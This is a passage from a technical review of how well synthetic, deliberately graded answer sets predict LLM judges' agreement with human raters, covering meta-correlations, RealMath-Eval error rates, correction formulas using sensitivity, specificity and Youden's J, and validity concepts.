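They also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues saw the same trend and also found that models shared more errors when they had the same developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of newer models used as judges were about as correlated between companies as within them.

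Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given instructions meant to prevent those errors. Unclear rubrics or disagreement among the human raters could explain part of this overlap.

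### Using several generators

Using several generators makes a graded set less dependent on one model's style and typical errors. If at least one comes from a different family than the judge, the tester can also check whether the judge does better or worse on its own family's answers. Testers should report results separately for each generator, since an average would hide differences like those in MAWILE and JUDGEREVA. The comparison is more precise if every generator answers the same questions. If two generators answer different sets of 100 questions and the judge grades about 80% of the answers correctly, a difference of less than about 11 points could be chance.

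Adding generators won't supply an error that all of them treat as correct. Such errors have to come from people, for example from students' marked work or experts' corrections of models' answers. A generator can still write the flawed answer if the prompt names the error. A person should check these answers against a reliable reference, because a validator that makes the same mistake may reject them as error-free.

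## Whether results on synthetic answers predict agreement with people

Even if every answer in a graded set has its intended quality and no shortcut reveals the grade, a model still wrote the answers for the test. In practice, automatic graders mark answers from students or competing AI systems, and a tester wants to know how well their verdicts will match people's. Some evidence suggests that synthetic answers can show which of several graders agrees best with people, but they are a poor guide to how often a given grader will agree.

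### Ranking text metrics on damaged texts

Eigler and colleagues made the most direct comparison, although they tested text metrics rather than judges. A text metric is a formula or small model that scores a text by comparing it with a reference. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases the two share, and COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations.

A language model received a reference text and one of six damage levels. These are the levels for question answering, with invented examples for the question "Who first walked on the Moon?" and the reference answer "Neil Armstrong, in July 1969":

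| Level | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paraphrase with the same meaning | It was Neil Armstrong, who did so in July 1969 |
| 1 | Simpler or more general wording | Armstrong, in 1969 |
| 2 | A missing detail | Neil Armstrong |
| 3 | A plausible wrong detail | Neil Armstrong, in July 1967 |
| 4 | A wrong subject or object | Buzz Aldrin, in July 1969 |
| 5 | A confident answer that is completely wrong | Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961 |

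The researchers used three open models (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 30B) to degrade the answers. They ran each model with and without examples in the prompt, which gave six synthetic versions of each collection. They then tested seven families of metrics (BLEU, ROUGE, chrF, METEOR, BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT) in four settings each, for a total of 28 metrics.

They calculated two Spearman correlations for each metric i, one on real texts that people had rated and one on the damaged texts:

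r_hum(i) = ρ(scores from metric i, human ratings)

r_syn(i) = ρ(scores from metric i, −damage level)

The minus sign is there because a higher level means a worse text. The meta-correlation compares the two lists of 28 results:

MC = ρ(r_hum, r_syn).

A meta-correlation of 1 means that the metrics rank in the same order on the damaged texts as they do against human ratings. The table gives the lowest and highest values from the six synthetic versions.

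| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Questions in Slovak | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| MOCHA (reading comprehension in English) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Translation from Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation from English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation from English to Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

For summaries of news articles, the meta-correlation reached 0.83 with Qwen but was only 0.04 in one version with Llama 3.3. For translation from English to Hausa and from Xhosa to Zulu, it was never above 0.54. Eigler and colleagues say the result for English to Czech was poor because nearly all the real translations are good and therefore hard to rank.

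The high values for Czech to Ukrainian are partly an artefact of including ROUGE, whose standard version discards most Cyrillic characters and so can't score Ukrainian text properly. Its four settings came last on both the human ratings and the damaged texts, which alone would give an expected meta-correlation of 0.37 even if the other 24 metrics were in random order. Removing ROUGE would lower the range from 0.79–0.95 to roughly 0.67–0.91, by a calculation from the published figures, so most of the agreement is genuine.

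The wording of the instructions for damaging answers mattered little. Five wordings for the Czech questions gave average meta-correlations of 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the model and prompt, with standard deviations below 0.06. The choice of generator mattered much more. On MOCHA, Qwen reached a meta-correlation of 0.87 without examples, while Llama 4 Scout reached only 0.21. Without human ratings, a tester cannot know which result to expect.

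The 28 metrics also aren't independent, because they come from only seven families. The four settings of BLEU, for example, tend to do well or badly together. A high meta-correlation may therefore mostly show that testing on damaged texts ranks the seven families correctly.

### A correct ranking with the wrong numbers

The best result for Czech, a meta-correlation of 0.96, came from Qwen without examples. The simplest version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.48 on the human ratings but only 0.13 on Qwen's damaged texts. The best setting of chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.51 respectively. chrF ranked above BLEU on both, but the correlations on the damaged texts were too low, by 0.35 for BLEU and 0.16 for chrF.

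The Moon example suggests why. The simplest version of BLEU measures the share of an answer's words that are in the reference. The level 0 paraphrase contains all five words of the reference but is ten words long, so it scores 50%. The level 3 answer has five words, and only the year is wrong, so it scores 80%. BLEU is therefore especially inaccurate on answers with many paraphrases and small factual changes, and real answers may contain fewer of both.

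Damage levels also differ from the marks a person would give. The question asks only who walked on the Moon, so a teacher might give full marks to levels 0, 1 and 2, and perhaps level 3. A grader that ranked the answers exactly by damage level would then disagree with the teacher.

Judges are also language models, so they may share the generator's mistakes. Eigler and colleagues consider this circularity critical mainly when the same model generates and judges the answers, which they avoided through their choice of metrics. A meta-correlation of 0.9 for text metrics is therefore no evidence that a graded set would rank judges equally well, and it doesn't mean that a judge will agree with people 90% of the time.

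### The same judges on real and synthetic answers

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on human and synthetic answers to the same questions. The human answers were 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students, 16 to each of 14 mathematics problems. Language models of varying ability, playing the role of a student, wrote another 224 answers to these problems. Experts marked both sets with the same step-by-step rubric, and four judges scored them with the rubric and a reference solution in the prompt.

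The table shows how often each judge was at least two points away from the expert's mark.

| Judge | Synthetic answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The ranking was nearly the same on synthetic and real answers. Gemini and Qwen changed places, but the difference between them on real answers could be due to chance. Gemini's error rate more than doubled on real answers, while DeepSeek's rose by about an eighth, so a tester couldn't have predicted the real error rates by adding a fixed amount to the synthetic ones.

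Gemini matched the expert's mark exactly on 68% of the synthetic answers but only 38% of the real ones. A vague marking scheme doesn't explain the difficulty with real answers, because when a second person marked 50 of them, the two human marks were identical 82% of the time and never two or more points apart. Gemini's most common serious mistake was to give partial credit after a calculation error when the rubric allowed none.

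Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 inaccurately marked student answers in a tidy, standard format. Gemini's marks were still off by at least two points on 89% of them, so untidy writing explains little of the gap. The students' errors were more varied than the models', and the next steps in their answers were harder for a small language model to predict. This may be why the judges marked the students' answers less accurately, although the study can't establish the cause. The students' answers also went through handwriting recognition and translation into English, which may have introduced mistakes despite several checks.

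These synthetic answers were not a graded set. The models were imitating students, not writing to set grades, and experts supplied the marks. The study therefore shows that error rates can fail to carry over even when the labels on the synthetic answers are reliable. (All four judges now have successors, which may do better on both sets.)

### The mix of gaps

A graded set also contains a different mix of comparisons from real use. Let w be the share of real pairs in which the two answers are close in quality. If a judge is right on a share a_close of those pairs and a share a_large of the others, its overall accuracy is

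A = w × a_close + (1 − w) × a_large.

Suppose a judge gets 99% of pairs right when the quality gap is large and 62% when it is small. A graded set with only large gaps gives it 99%. If nine real pairs in ten are close, its accuracy in use is

0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 99% = 65.7%.

If only half of the real pairs were close, the judge's accuracy would be 80.5%. The judge is the same in each case, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of the answers it was measured on.

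The mix of large and small gaps can also reverse a ranking. A second judge that scores 97% on large gaps and 70% on small ones would score lower than the first on the graded set. But if nine in ten pairs were close, it would score higher, by 72.7% to 65.7%. Judges can differ in this way. For example, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B tied on the full set of planted errors from Li and colleagues but were 9 points apart on the harder subset.

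A tester could have people estimate w from a sample of real pairs and then use the formula. This assumes that a judge does equally well on synthetic and real pairs with the same gap. The results from Mao and colleagues make that doubtful, so the figure for close pairs should come from real answers if possible.

Correlations depend on the mix in a similar way. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true quality of the answers has standard deviation s, the correlation between score and quality is

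s / √(s² + 0.5²).

Four answers with qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation (s) of 1.12, which gives a correlation of 0.91. For real answers with an s of 0.3, the same judge's correlation is only 0.51, although its errors are no larger.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same effect in KR-20, a statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank answers. Because KR-20 requires no human labels, a tester might be tempted to report it as the judge's reliability. In a simulation that fixed the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality.

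Zhu also computed KR-20 for two sets of verdicts on 180 constructed science answers. It was 0.523 for the correct verdicts and 0.522 for those of Claude Haiku 4.5, so most of what looked like the judge's reliability came from the set of answers. On an earlier, easier version of the set, marks from judges in the same model family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct marks. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the answers and the value for error-free marks beside any such coefficient.

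### Correcting real scores with synthetic error rates

The difference between synthetic and real answers does most harm when testers use a judge's results on one to correct its scores on the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the correction, which comes from medical screening. It depends on two properties of the judge:

- Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
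- Specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.

If a share θ of the answers is really correct, the judge accepts q₁ of those and 1 − q₀ of the rest. The share it accepts is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the corrected share of correct answers:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a chatbot's answers. On a graded set its sensitivity and specificity were both 98%, so the tester calculates

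θ = (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.78/0.96 = 81%.

On the chatbot's real answers, however, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity only 60%. The true figure is

θ = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40/0.55 = 73%.

The raw score was 7 points too high, and the correction made it slightly worse.

A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the mistake. With 1,000 chatbot answers and 1,000 synthetic ones, half of them correct, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of about 78% to 84%. The interval allows for chance in both samples but assumes the judge's error rates are the same on both. Adding more synthetic answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

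The correction remains valid if the proportion of correct answers differs between the two sets, but it assumes that the judge accepts correct answers at the same rate in both sets and rejects incorrect ones at the same rate. Equal rejection rates are unlikely if the two sets contain different kinds of incorrect answers. A judge that rejects every off-topic and nonsensical answer and 94% of the partly correct ones has a specificity of 98% on a graded set with equal numbers of all three. If the chatbot's incorrect answers are nearly all fluent and plausible, the off-topic and nonsensical grades contribute almost nothing to the judge's specificity in use.

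The two rates therefore have to come from real answers that people have marked. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from the chatbot, the tester in the example could estimate its accuracy to within about 9 points. This interval is much wider than the synthetic one, but it is centred near the right value.

People's marks can also be used to estimate the chatbot's accuracy directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses for the same number of marks. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge to help, even if it marks unlimited answers for free. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another collection, AlpacaEval.

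### Corrections that point the wrong way

Real answers from one system may not be suitable for correcting another system's score either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines this with a measure known as Youden's J:

J = q₀ + q₁ − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. A one-point error grows to 1.8 points when J is 0.55, and to more than 10 points when J is 0.09.

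Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, mainly because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong ones. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
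| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One pair of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, with marked answers from each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

PPI++ starts with the accuracy on a sample whose correct marks are known, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on that sample and on the remaining answers. It gives a poor judge less weight. Here it was the only method to show Gemma clearly ahead, but it greatly exaggerated the lead. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates raised the original error from 17.5 points to 37.8.

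A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern. The models were almost equal on mathematics, and J was higher there, but the shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference in J between models, and confidence intervals for both. A low J or a large difference is a reason to make weaker claims, but easy synthetic answers can hide either one. In the earlier example, J is 0.96 on the graded set and 0.55 on the chatbot's answers.

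### Known-groups validity

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test a new questionnaire for depression. They might compare the scores of people who have a diagnosis with those of people who don't. If the diagnosed group doesn't score higher, something is wrong with the questionnaire or the diagnoses. This kind of evidence is called known-groups validity. A graded set provides it for judges, with the answers of each grade forming a group.

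Separating the groups is necessary but is only weak evidence. A questionnaire that asked only about sleep might also give higher scores to people with depression, because many of them sleep badly, but it could still be useless for telling whether a patient's depression had improved. Similarly, a program that counted words ranked the four Moon answers perfectly without measuring whether they were correct.

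*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas from psychology and the social sciences to judges, and lists seven kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. The closest to known-groups validity is "hypothesis validity", which means that the results fit what people already know about the thing being measured. Others concern whether the measure covers every relevant aspect, picks up something else by mistake, or predicts related outcomes. A graded set provides little evidence on most of these.

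This position paper argues that researchers adopted judges too quickly, on four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can be used at large scale, and save money. It is based on a selective reading of the literature, so it doesn't show how often judges fail. Its most useful point here is that agreement with people, the usual evidence for a judge, can validate the judge only if the human ratings are themselves valid, and researchers often collect those ratings inconsistently.

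SummEval is a collection of news summaries rated by people. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, using a written definition. Later studies compared automatic judges with these ratings but had the judges score single summaries or pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study gave the judge no definition of fluency. Low agreement could therefore come from the different instructions, and high agreement wouldn't prove that the judge and the raters were measuring the same thing.

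Human votes can also reward the wrong features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that a predictor using only surface features could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would give about 50%. Part of a judge's agreement with those votes may therefore come from similar tastes in length and layout. (People may also prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, so the overlap isn't all bias.)

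They then tested seven judges on scientific claims with small edits, and had people decide whether each edit changed how well the evidence supported the claim. They set thresholds so that at least 90% of verdicts would stay the same after harmless edits. An average of 94.5% did, but only 31.9% of the meaningful edits changed the verdict. The judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader, for example by extending it from one river basin to all of them, than when it made the claim more certain. Tests that only use answers with large differences in quality wouldn't reveal this weakness.

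*LLJ Cards* (2026) provides guiding questions for people who use judges, and treats a measurement as valid only if its scores can be interpreted in terms of a clearly defined concept. For a graded set, this means defining "better" before comparing the judge with anyone. A judge that measures factual accuracy may disagree with people who were asked which answer was more helpful, and both may be right.

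### When no human grades exist

For many languages and new tasks, synthetic answers are the only test available. The results for Czech and Slovak questions suggest that damaged texts can work well for choosing between text metrics, and Eigler and colleagues recommend using such texts when human ratings are unavailable or too expensive. A Czech team could use them to reject a metric whose scores barely change when facts are wrong, without first paying people to mark thousands of answers.

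The method seems least reliable for languages with few human ratings, such as Hausa and Zulu, where it would be most useful. The generator has to write well in the language, and the meta-correlations for these two were low. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task or language may still need a small pilot with human ratings, since nobody can calculate a meta-correlation without them.

Even successful synthetic tests may depend on some human labels. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) discusses ARES, a tool for testing systems that search documents before answering. ARES generates its own questions and answers, and its rankings of systems agreed well with the true rankings. But it used 150 human labels in each subject area to calibrate its judges, so the result may not hold for synthetic data alone.

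A pilot of that size can give a rough estimate of agreement with people. If a judge matches people on 120 of 150 randomly chosen real answers, its agreement rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 73% to 86%. Unell and colleagues estimate that a label from a medical expert costs $42, so labeling each answer once would cost about $6,300. A larger graded set would cost less, but it couldn't be used to estimate this agreement rate.
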